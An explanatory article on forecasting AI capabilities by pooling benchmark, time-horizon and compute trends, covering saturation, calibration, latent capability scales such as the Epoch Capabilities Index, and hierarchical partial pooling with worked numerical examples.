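# Forecasting AI Capabilities by Pooling Many Benchmark and Compute Trends

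## What is forecast, from which data, and what calibration means

AI capability forecasts are probabilistic predictions of what AI models will be able to do in the future. Most quantitative forecasts extend trends in past measurements, such as test scores, the length of tasks that AI models complete, or the amount of computation developers use for training. Many of these trends have only a few data points, so pooled forecasting fits many trends together, letting the well-measured ones inform estimates for the poorly measured ones.

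Most of the measurements come from benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) adopts a definition from earlier work, in which a benchmark combines test datasets with performance metrics, represents a task or capability, and gives a community of researchers a shared framework for comparing AI models. The simplest benchmark is a fixed list of questions, scored by the share a model answers correctly.

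Suppose someone wants to forecast when AI will manage a week of software engineering without supervision, using a benchmark of 200 questions released 22 months ago. The best model scored 12% at release, and the record rose to 25% in month 5, 31% in month 7, 62% in month 14, 70% in month 16 and 91% in month 22. A straight line through these six points passes 100% in month 24, but no score can exceed 100%. A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and levels off at 100%, avoids this problem and predicts 99% for month 34. If progress from month 22 to month 34 ran at half the earlier pace, the curve would reach 96%, and at double the pace 99.9%. The benchmark can no longer distinguish these rates of progress, and its six scores don't show how any of them relates to a week of engineering work.

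### The series and their defects

A series is a set of dated measurements of one quantity, such as the best score on one benchmark. The most common defect of benchmark series is saturation, which *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines as the loss of reliable power to tell the top models apart. Its saturation index is based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, divided by the standard error of that gap. A benchmark counts as highly saturated when this ratio is below about 0.6. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 met the criterion, as did 42.9% of those released within the previous 24 months, so using a new benchmark offers limited protection against saturation. The exact count depends on how the index treats the size of the test set, but the ranking of benchmarks hardly changes. The index also includes benchmarks on which all the top models are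 stuck at the same low score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, says that leading benchmarks usually saturate in under two years.

Saturation harms a forecast well before the score reaches 100%. A score s averaged over n questions has a standard error of about √(s(1 − s)/n). This error shrinks near 100%, but the curve flattens faster, so the error covers more progress. On the benchmark with 200 questions, a band of two standard errors either side of the score covers three months of progress at the fitted pace when the score is 50%, five and a half months at 91%, and almost a year at 97%.

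Benchmark difficulty is also hard to estimate at the bottom of the curve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. A single benchmark is informative only in the middle range of its scores, and the best models may move through that range in a year.

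Scores also depend on who runs the test. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, obtained a mean score of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points, for one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice benchmark. The developer had reported 65%. Epoch AI attributes such gaps to differences in evaluation settings, which many testers do not publish. A series that mixes sources can therefore jump when no model has improved. Many scores are also missing. After dropping every model with three or fewer results, Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

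The time horizon is a different kind of series, which measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it partly because benchmarks saturate ever faster and cannot be used to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7. METR, a research non-profit, times skilled professionals on a set of mostly software tasks, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to the time professionals take. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in professionals' working time, at which its chance of success is 50%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives a 50% time horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4.

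This measure has no upper limit in principle, but any given set of tasks limits how high it can reliably go. In May 2026 METR added a warning to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks then in use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next update that November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

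Old points in the series can also change. When METR (2026) changed its tasks in January, it re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had a time horizon. It left out others because, for example, they were no longer publicly available. The human completion times used to calculate the horizons are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but it could change more if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger testers, a possible bias that remains untested.

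Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, cannot saturate. But it measures an input, so a forecaster still has to relate compute to capability. Epoch AI has compute estimates for only some models. The growth rate of training compute may also change. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that a related series, the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, after a faster surge in 2023.

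In all these series, forecasters usually care about the frontier, the highest capability that any model released up to a given date has reached. The frontier is a running maximum, so it stays flat between records and then jumps, at dates that developers choose. A lucky score stays in it until another model scores higher. If five models all have a true score of 80% and each measurement has a standard error of 3 points, the best of the five measured scores will average 83.5%. Missing a release biases the measured frontier downward. METR says that its published horizons are not a complete record of the most capable models, and after its May 2026 update it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as unmeasured.

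### Local, global and pooled models

A local model forecasts a series from that series alone, as the logistic curve through six scores does. The alternatives differ in how much information they let the series share, which can be shown with an invented example of three benchmarks. The quantity to estimate is the yearly growth in the log-odds of the best score s, ln(s/(1 − s)). A logistic curve is a straight line on this scale, so its growth rate is constant.

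| Benchmark | Number of scores | Local estimate (standard error) | Complete pooling | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 1.8 (0.2) | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| B | 8 | 2.4 (0.3) | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| C | 3 | 5.0 (1.5) | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Complete pooling gives all three benchmarks the same growth rate, here an average of the local estimates that gives more weight to the precise ones. Partial pooling treats the three true rates as draws from a shared distribution. The last column uses an assumed standard deviation of 0.5 for that distribution. Benchmark A has plenty of data, so its estimate barely changes, while C has only three scores, so its estimate moves most of the way to the group average. If the best score on C is now 50%, the local estimate implies a score of 92% in half a year, and the partially pooled estimate implies 78%.

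A global model is a single forecasting function whose parameters are fitted to all series together. It might take the last two scores of any benchmark and the time to the next release, and return the next score. All 23 scores in the table would help to train it. A global model can give A and C different forecasts even though they share every parameter, because each benchmark's own history is an input. Neural networks of this type have become common in business forecasting. *Neural forecasting* (Benidis, Rangapuram and colleagues, 2020) names demand for items at large online retailers as one use. A retailer has far more series than AI forecasters do, and the retail series are longer and more regular.

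Pooling can make estimates more accurate by accepting some bias in exchange for lower variance. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, where bias is the amount by which the estimate is off on average. Suppose that the true growth rate of C is 3.0. The local estimate has no bias, but its variance is 1.5², or 2.25. The completely pooled estimate is too low by about 1.0 and hardly varies, so its expected squared error is about 1.03, less than half as large. For A, complete pooling increases the error. If A's true rate is 1.8, the expected squared error is 0.04 for the local estimate and 0.07 for the pooled one. Complete pooling improves the estimate for the sparse series but worsens it for the rich one. Partial pooling is a way to keep most of the improvement while losing less accuracy on the rich series. It still depends on a judgement that the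 three benchmarks belong together. If C really does grow at 5.0, its local estimate is already correct and pooling makes it worse.

The tradeoff also appears in real AI data. METR's original method estimates an overall level for each AI model and a slope that describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian compared this with a version, first tried in work for METR, in which all 26 AI models in their data share one slope. On data held out from the fit, the shared slope did better on all but one of 12 accuracy measures. This is good evidence that separate slopes mostly fitted noise. It is only weak evidence about forecasting, because neither version uses release dates and the test did not involve predicting the performance of later models.

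### Predictive distributions and calibration

A forecast of one number, such as "94% in June", leaves out how far off it may be. A predictive distribution gives probabilities to all possible values of the future observation. It can be summarised by intervals, such as an 80% interval, which is a range that the forecaster believes has an 80% probability of containing the observation. Coverage is the share of actual outcomes that fall inside such intervals. A forecaster is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur, so that about 80 of 100 outcomes fall inside the 80% intervals and about half inside the 50% intervals. Sharpness is the narrowness of the predictive distribution, and it depends only on the forecast.

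A useful forecast must be both calibrated and sharp. Suppose a forecaster predicts the next model's score on 100 benchmarks and gives the same 80% interval each time, from 15% to 92%, because 80% of past scores fell in that range. If the future resembles the past, about 80 outcomes will fall inside the interval, so the forecaster is calibrated. But the forecast is useless because it is the same for a benchmark where the record is 20% and one where it is 88%. Suppose a second forecaster's 80% interval is always the last record plus or minus one point. These intervals are very sharp, but if only 22 of the 100 outcomes fall inside them, the forecaster is badly calibrated. Forecasters usually aim for the sharpest forecast that is still calibrated, and scoring rules combine sharpness and calibration into a single number.

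Average coverage can mislead when many of the benchmarks are saturated. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% intervals for 100 benchmarks, and 50 of them are near their ceilings. Almost any interval just below 100% will contain the next score on those 50. If the intervals contain all of those scores but only 60% of the scores on the other 50, average coverage is 80%. The forecaster looks calibrated but is overconfident on the benchmarks where the outcome was in doubt.

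Checking calibration requires many outcomes, and AI forecasting has few. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 20 independent 80% intervals should expect anywhere from 13 to 19 of them to contain the outcome, which is an observed coverage of 65% to 95%. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The common substitute is a backtest, in which the forecaster uses only the data available at some past date and compares the forecast with what followed. The values published at that date are hard to recover if the maintainer of the series has since re-estimated them.

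### Three forecast targets

A forecast of AI capability can be about one of three things: the next model's score on a known benchmark, the capability of the best future models on a scale common to many benchmarks, or the date when AI reaches a milestone. A method that predicts one of these well will not necessarily predict the others well.

The next score is the easiest to forecast and check, because the range of possible values is known and the result is often available within months. The question must still name the evaluator and the settings, because the ten-point gap on GPQA Diamond is larger than many differences between successive models. The score also describes only one model, which may be a small, cheap model that does not advance the frontier.

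Forecasting the frontier requires a scale with no maximum score. Such scales estimate each AI model's latent capability, an unobserved number inferred statistically from its scores on many benchmarks. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho and colleagues used an earlier version of this approach and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Forecasts made this way can be checked against later scores and can turn out to be wrong. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on the ECI, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described as higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted.

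Forecasting the date of a milestone requires everything that a frontier forecast requires, plus two more things, one of which is a definition of the milestone. Sarma and colleagues cite a large survey of experts in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, though the two may sound like the same event to a layperson.

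The other is the milestone's position on the scale. With a growth rate of 0.55 units a year, a threshold 1.65 units above today's frontier is three years away, and the confidence interval for the rate alone widens that to between two and a half and three and two-thirds years. An error in the level also shifts the date, even when the trend is right. If time horizons double every five months, as Ho and colleagues' trend roughly implies, an error of a factor of 2.3 in the horizons moves the crossing date by six months. For many milestones, no one knows the threshold. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six AI models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. Even an exact forecast of those two ECI scores would not have given a date for the first model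 to meet that standard.

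## Placing scores from different benchmarks on one capability scale

Each benchmark is informative only in the middle range of its scores, so a long-run trend has to combine several benchmarks. Ho and colleagues connect benchmarks through the models that have scores on more than one. Their method estimates a latent capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, all on one scale.

### The equation and its fit

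One equation predicts the score of AI model m on benchmark b:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how fast the score rises around that point, and it depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can answer most of them, so the slope is steep. With a slope of 4, the score rises from 20% to 80% over 0.7 units of capability, which takes about 15 months at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year, and with a slope of 2 it takes twice as long.

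The equation resembles those of item response theory, which estimates students' ability and the difficulty of exam questions from their answers. Item response theory normally uses right and wrong answers to individual questions, but Ho and colleagues use average scores on whole benchmarks because many benchmarks have no public question-level results. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so a steady rise in capability over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

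The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed scores, plus a small penalty on large parameter values. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the penalty for an earlier version of its index as 0.1/(M + 2B − 2) times the sum of all the squared parameters, where M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, the denominator is 253, the number of free parameters. A capability of 2.5 then adds about as much to the total as a prediction error of five percentage points on one score. The penalty therefore hardly affects models with many scores, but it pulls poorly measured ones towards zero.

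The scores alone don't determine the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty keeps the differences between them the same, so the predicted scores don't change. Doubling every slope while halving every capability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions either. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of everyday reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. A capability of 0 then means a predicted score of 50% on WinoGrande, and GPT-5's estimated capability of 2.65 means a predicted score of 93%. Fixing the scale with a different benchmark makes little difference to the estimates.

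### Comparing two models that share no benchmark

Suppose model X has a score only on benchmark P, model Y has a score only on benchmark Q, and model Z has scores on both. In this invented example, the scores marked "predicted" come from the equation.

| Model | Score on P | Score on Q | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 6% (predicted) | 0.41 |
| Z | 80% | 30% | 1.39 |
| Y | 90% (predicted) | 70% | 2.23 |

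Let P be the anchor, with difficulty 0 and slope 1, and let Q have a slope of 2. On P, a model's capability is the log-odds of its score, so X has a capability of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, and Z has 1.39. Z's score of 30% on Q has log-odds of −0.85. Dividing by the slope of 2 puts Z 0.42 units below Q's difficulty, so that difficulty is 1.81. Y scores 70% on Q, which puts it 0.42 units above that difficulty, at 2.23. Y is about 1.8 units ahead of X.

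The comparison between X and Y depends entirely on Z. If a lucky run had raised Z's score on P to 83%, the difficulty of Q and the capability of Y would both rise by 0.2 units, which is more than four months of frontier progress, while X's capability would not change. Z's scores alone also can't determine the slope of Q. If the slope were 1, Y would be 2.7 units ahead of X. A second model with scores on both benchmarks would determine the slope. For example, scores of 90% on P and 68% on Q would confirm a slope of about 2. Ho and colleagues excluded models with three or fewer scores to keep such links between benchmarks strong. When they relaxed this rule, more models had implausibly high or low capability estimates.

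### The fit, the frontier trend and time horizons

Ho and colleagues took their data from Epoch AI's benchmark collection. Epoch AI ran five of the benchmarks itself and got the other results from outside sources, where the test settings often varied between models. To check the fit, Ho and colleagues repeatedly held out a tenth of the 1,324 scores and predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variance, with a typical error of about ten percentage points.

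Part of that R² comes from differences in benchmark difficulty, since knowing that every model does badly on a hard benchmark explains a lot of the variation. Calculating R² separately for each benchmark avoids this, and the average was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. The method did worse where developers seem to have specialised. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models scored lower than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. None of these checks tests forecasting, because the held-out scores were selected at random rather than taken from later models.

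The headline trend is 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. It depends little on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping a random part of the benchmarks, the median trend was 0.54 and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date matters more. The main analysis begins in 2023, and adding the sparse earlier data lowers the trend to 0.42 (interval 0.37 to 0.46, which barely overlaps the original). This fits the acceleration that Ho and colleagues detected in 2024. The published interval therefore leaves out an important source of uncertainty, the choice of starting date.

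The units have no meaning outside the model, so Ho and colleagues also related capability to METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models with both measures, then tested it on the others. The R² was 0.85. Scores on GPQA Diamond alone gave 0.75, and the median across 18 individual benchmarks was 0.62. The fitted relationship is

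time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C_m − 4.58)

This gives 3.8 minutes for GPT-4, close to the estimate of about four minutes that Nguyen and Fithian report, and about three hours for GPT-5.

Ho and colleagues put the implied doubling time of the time horizon at about five months in their main text and about four in a footnote. The footnote is right, because ln 2/(3.69 × 0.55) is 0.34 years, or 4.1 months. A doubling time of five months would require a trend of 0.45 units a year, which is the bottom of the confidence interval. If the time horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, a crossing date moves by about five months with the corrected figure, instead of six.

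The R² of 0.85 probably overstates how closely the two measures are related, because both rise with release date and any two quantities that rise over the same period will be correlated. Repeating the test on the current ECI would also be less informative, because the index now includes METR's time horizons, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*.

### How Epoch AI builds the current index

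The ECI applies the same equation to a larger dataset of 59 benchmarks and 264 models, none released before 2023. Epoch AI first adjusts the scores for guessing. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random answers earn 25%, so the adjustment turns a raw score of 25% into zero and 70% into 60%. Epoch AI also adjusts for faulty questions. In the first version of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, 43% of the questions in the first three tiers had errors. A perfect model would therefore score only about 57%, so the adjustment turns a raw score of 40% into about 70%.

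Many models have several scores on the same benchmark, for example at different levels of reasoning effort. Epoch AI keeps the highest, because the index should reflect the upper end of what a model can do. This favors models with more test runs, which have more chances of a lucky score.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* requires a model to have at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90% to be included. Previously, any four scores were enough, so a model could qualify with four saturated ones. Models that qualify under the new rule keep all their scores, including those near 0% or 100%.

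Epoch AI has replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which starts with a prior distribution over the plausible values of each parameter and uses the scores to update it to a posterior distribution. Capabilities and difficulties have wide, flat priors. The slopes are partially pooled through a shared distribution whose spread the fit also estimates.

The new Bayesian fit also penalises a five-point error more heavily at 97% than at 50%, whereas least squares penalises both equally. Five points near the ceiling is a much larger difference in capability. The new fit assumes that scores vary around the prediction μ with a standard deviation of 2ν√(μ(1 − μ)), where ν is the benchmark's noise level. If ν is 10 points, the standard deviation is 10 points at a predicted score of 50%, 6 at 90% and 2 at 99%.

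The intervals come from thousands of random draws from the posterior distribution, each a complete set of plausible capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Epoch AI rescales every draw so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These two scores therefore have no uncertainty, and the other models' intervals describe positions relative to them. A model's published ECI is its average across the draws, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. For example, o1-mini's interval is 133.0 to 138.0. That width equals about four months of progress at 14 points a year, the pace Epoch AI has measured since September 2024. The intervals don't include the risk that the benchmarks or the one-dimensional equation are poor choices.

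On a given benchmark, ten extra ECI points always multiply the odds s/(1 − s) by the same factor, but that factor differs between benchmarks. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, yet raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. An ECI value is also harder to interpret than a time horizon, which Nguyen and Fithian describe as a tradeoff of combining many benchmarks. According to Epoch AI, five ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index launched. New data can also change the ECI of old models, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together.

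### Anthropic's internal index

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, to detect whether its models had begun to improve faster. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the public and internal data, so the AECI is vulnerable to the same kind of error as the comparison through Z. Anthropic warns that AECI and ECI values are not comparable.

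Anthropic calculates its intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the range that contains 95% of the results. Unlike Epoch AI's intervals, these show how much the estimate depends on which benchmarks are included. They are probably still too narrow, because for a simple average, leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks produces only half the spread that a new set of the same size as the full one would. Even so, Mythos Preview's intervals are wide, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

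Anthropic tested whether its progress had accelerated by fitting one straight line to its frontier models before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it. The later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on which of the three models before Mythos Preview was the breakpoint. According to third-party notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the ratio of 4.3 comes from slopes of 15.7 and 67.4 points a year, and the later line covers only the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The other two breakpoints give ratios of about 2. Anthropic also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break in the trend. It concluded that its progress had sped up, but attributed the gains it could identify to human research and not to help from AI.

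### Whether one dimension is enough

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe an AI model. They chose one dimension because it was the simplest to test, and they defend the choice because it predicts most benchmark scores well and produces rankings that broadly match users' experience. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly. Among 17 benchmarks with enough models in common, the median rank correlation is 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

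Some of this agreement comes from the spread in the models' release dates. Models released years apart differ on almost any task, as Epoch AI points out, so benchmarks with sparse data over a long period will look more alike than they are. A stricter test would compare only models released within a few months of each other.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis to look for further dimensions. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. The first component accounted for about half the variance and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks, as a general capability should. The second accounted for only slightly more variance than it would in random data. It had positive weights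 on agent tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights on video, visual physics and the hardest FrontierMath problems. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. The analysis estimated each model's missing scores from the five models most similar to it, which may have made the general component look stronger than it is.

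The analysis offers two explanations for the large first component. In the deep explanation, a single underlying ability drives performance on all tasks. In the contingent explanation, the skills are unrelated but improve together because customers want all of them and developers invest in each. Past benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. A pooled trend should carry over to a new kind of task if the general ability is real, but otherwise it lasts only while developers keep investing in every skill, and a neglected skill can fall behind. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

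Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each model's general ECI with versions that each use benchmarks from only one domain. Across most generations, Claude models have scored higher on software engineering than their general ECI suggests. Their deficit in mathematics may be shrinking, and is within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These domain indices can show that one developer's models are unusually good at something, but not whether AI in general is improving faster at coding than at mathematics. Epoch AI scales them all to rise at the same overall pace as the general ECI, which removes any difference in growth rates that a forecaster could measure.

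Other researchers also disagree on the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one study that found three factors in language models' scores (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another that found only one. Ho and colleagues suggest a multidimensional version as future work, and the ECI now has an extension with four skill axes.

### Errors in the distances between models

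A forecast depends on the distances between models as well as their order. If an error stretches the part of the scale that covers models from 2024 to 2026, the estimated growth rate rises even though every model keeps its rank.

New benchmarks are one source of such errors. Suppose that the best models have a capability of 2.5 and score 3% on a new benchmark, and that their capability grows by 0.55 units a year. With a slope of 4, the benchmark's difficulty would be 3.4, and the best models would reach 50% in about 19 months. With a slope of 2, the difficulty would be 4.2, and reaching 50% would take about 38 months. It is hard to tell these cases apart from the existing scores, because both curves are almost flat at that level. If new benchmarks mostly look harder than they are, as Ho and colleagues suspect, a forecast based on them would put the 50% date too late.

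Benchmark weighting is another source of error. If someone splits a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, the fit gives it double weight. Suppose a model's score on one benchmark implies a capability of 2.0 and its score on another implies 2.6. With equal weights, the estimate is 2.3. Splitting the first benchmark lowers the estimate to 2.2, a change equal to about two months of progress, without adding any new information. This problem also affects the current ECI, which includes two versions of ARC-AGI, two of OSWorld and separate entries for different tiers of FrontierMath.

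Fitting individual questions would avoid this problem but would also give more weight to benchmarks with more questions. *Messier* (2026) fitted a simple question-level model, in which all questions have the same slope, to its own collection of test results. Its ranking of 74 models correlated at 0.84 with the ECI ranking. The general order of models therefore doesn't depend on using whole-benchmark averages, though a rank correlation doesn't measure the distances between models.

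Scores can also rise because developers optimise for particular benchmarks or because the questions leak into training data. Ho and colleagues compared recent benchmarks that major developers report with ones they don't. Estimated capabilities were 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, or about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks produced a difference at least that large about a fifth of the time, so the result is weak evidence for or against such inflation.

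*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) provides the most direct test of distances. Zhu built a similar one-dimensional scale to measure how fast AI prices fall at constant quality, using 4,605 scores for 782 models, mainly from Epoch AI's collection. Ten older benchmarks link the early models to the recent ones. Zhu tested whether models with the same estimated capability but different release years scored differently on these linking benchmarks, and found a difference on six of the nine that the test could cover. Leaked questions would produce this pattern, but so could other differences between models from different years.

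Removing the six benchmarks left the ranking of 496 models almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.998. But when Zhu treated the capability estimates as exact, the removal changed the estimated fall in prices from 59% a year to 32%. Under the method chosen in advance, which allows for errors in those estimates, the change was smaller and might have been zero. Zhu concludes that agreement on how models rank does not justify claims about the distances between them.

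The same results are more reassuring for capability forecasts than for prices. The average capability of the models on sale rose by 1.48 standard deviations with all ten linking benchmarks and by 1.55 without the six. The price estimate changed because the relationship between price and capability changed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes a similar comparison for the frontier, using its own capability measure, built from a different set of benchmarks, and the ECI. Between March 2024 and October 2026, its measure rose by 1.24 standard deviations a year and the ECI by 1.16. These rates are within 7% of each other, although optimising for benchmarks in general could inflate both.

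Zhu could not establish whether capability has one dimension, because too many scores were missing to analyse the errors for further patterns. In a check on five benchmarks with question-level results, the median rank correlation with the general scale was 0.73, but the correlation for chess puzzles was only 0.10. The strongest fifth of models had standard errors less than half as large as those of the weakest fifth, because evaluators test frontier models on more benchmarks. Zhu's method also assumes the same error in log-odds at every score, so a score of 98% counts as much as a score of 50%, and saturation cannot widen the standard errors. This explains the apparent conflict with Anthropic's wide intervals for Mythos Preview.

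## Hierarchical partial pooling across benchmarks and models

A common scale makes scores from different benchmarks comparable, but it doesn't add data to a benchmark with only three dated scores. Hierarchical models, also called multilevel models, use partial pooling to partly make up for the missing data. The earlier example of partial pooling assumed a value for the spread of the shared distribution, but these models can estimate it from the data.

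### The shrinkage weight

Let b_j be the true growth rate of benchmark j, in log-odds of the best score per year, and let b̂_j be the estimate from that benchmark's own scores. The model has two levels:

b̂_j ~ Normal(b_j, s_j²)

b_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The first line describes measurement error, where s_j is the standard error of the benchmark's own estimate. The second describes real differences between benchmarks, whose true growth rates have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ.

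Suppose for now that the forecaster knows μ and τ. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of b_j given the estimate is proportional to the product of two normal densities:

exp(−(b̂_j − b_j)²/(2s_j²)) × exp(−(b_j − μ)²/(2τ²))

To find the peak, take the logarithm, differentiate with respect to b_j and set the result to zero. This gives (b̂_j − b_j)/s_j² = (b_j − μ)/τ². Solving for b_j gives the pooled estimate:

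w_j b̂_j + (1 − w_j)μ, where w_j = τ²/(τ² + s_j²)

The shrinkage weight w_j, which applies to the benchmark's own estimate, is close to 1 when s_j is small compared with τ and close to 0 when s_j is large. The remaining uncertainty about b_j has a standard deviation of s_j√w_j, which is always smaller than s_j. The table shows three cases with μ = 1.0 and τ = 0.3.

| Own estimate | Standard error | Weight on own estimate | Pooled estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
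|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.27 |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.09 |
| No data | – | 0 | 1.0 | 0.30 |

If the best score on the first benchmark is now 50%, the estimate from that benchmark alone implies a score of 88% in a year, with an 80% interval from 77% to 94%. The pooled estimate implies 77%, with an interval from 70% to 82%. Both intervals include only the uncertainty in the growth rate.

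The last row is a forecast for a benchmark that nobody has run yet. It assumes that the new benchmark is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling the order of the benchmarks would not change the joint probability of their growth rates. This assumption is doubtful for AI benchmarks, because people often design new ones around tasks that current models fail.

The same arithmetic applies to other quantities, including capability, and the standard errors can differ a lot. The LessWrong post *a benchmark is a sensor* uses a simple model in which a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath determines an AI model's ECI to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% determines it only to within 4 points. Since the weights depend on squared standard errors, the first score carries about 28 times as much information as the second.

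### Estimating the spread between benchmarks

The fit also has to estimate μ and τ. The benchmarks' own estimates differ partly because of measurement error and partly because the true growth rates differ. If all the standard errors equal s, the expected variance of the estimates is τ² + s², so subtracting s² from the observed variance gives an estimate of τ². For example, if the standard errors are 0.3 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5, then τ² is about 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, and τ is about 0.4. If the estimates had a standard deviation of 0.3 or less, measurement error alone could explain that spread. The estimate of τ would then be zero, which means complete pooling.

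τ is hard to estimate from only a few benchmarks. In this example, its 95% interval is 0.26 to 0.60 with 30 benchmarks, but 0 to 3.1 with three benchmarks and the same observed spread. With three, the weight on each benchmark's own estimate could be anywhere from 0 (complete pooling) to 0.99 (almost no pooling).

A Bayesian fit gives τ a prior distribution and averages over its plausible values. With three benchmarks, the prior largely determines the answer. Uncertainty in μ also widens the forecast for a benchmark with no data. If there are five benchmarks, each with a standard error of 0.6, and τ is 0.3, then μ has a standard error of 0.3. The forecast then has a standard deviation of 0.42, compared with 0.30 if μ were known exactly.

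*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations with hierarchical models, includes a real example of a model with very few groups. The example estimates Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rates in two domains, coding and reasoning. The prior for the standard deviation between domains is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2. But the estimated success rates are 47% for coding and 84% for reasoning, which are 1.8 apart in log-odds.

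If we treat those two rates as exact, the most likely value of the standard deviation is about 0.35 under this prior and 1.26 under a flat one. The choice of prior hardly affects the estimates for coding and reasoning, because each domain has more than a thousand answers, but it would matter a great deal for a third domain with no data. One standard deviation either side of the midpoint is a success rate of 60% to 75% under this prior, which excludes both measured domains, and 38% to 88% under the flat one.

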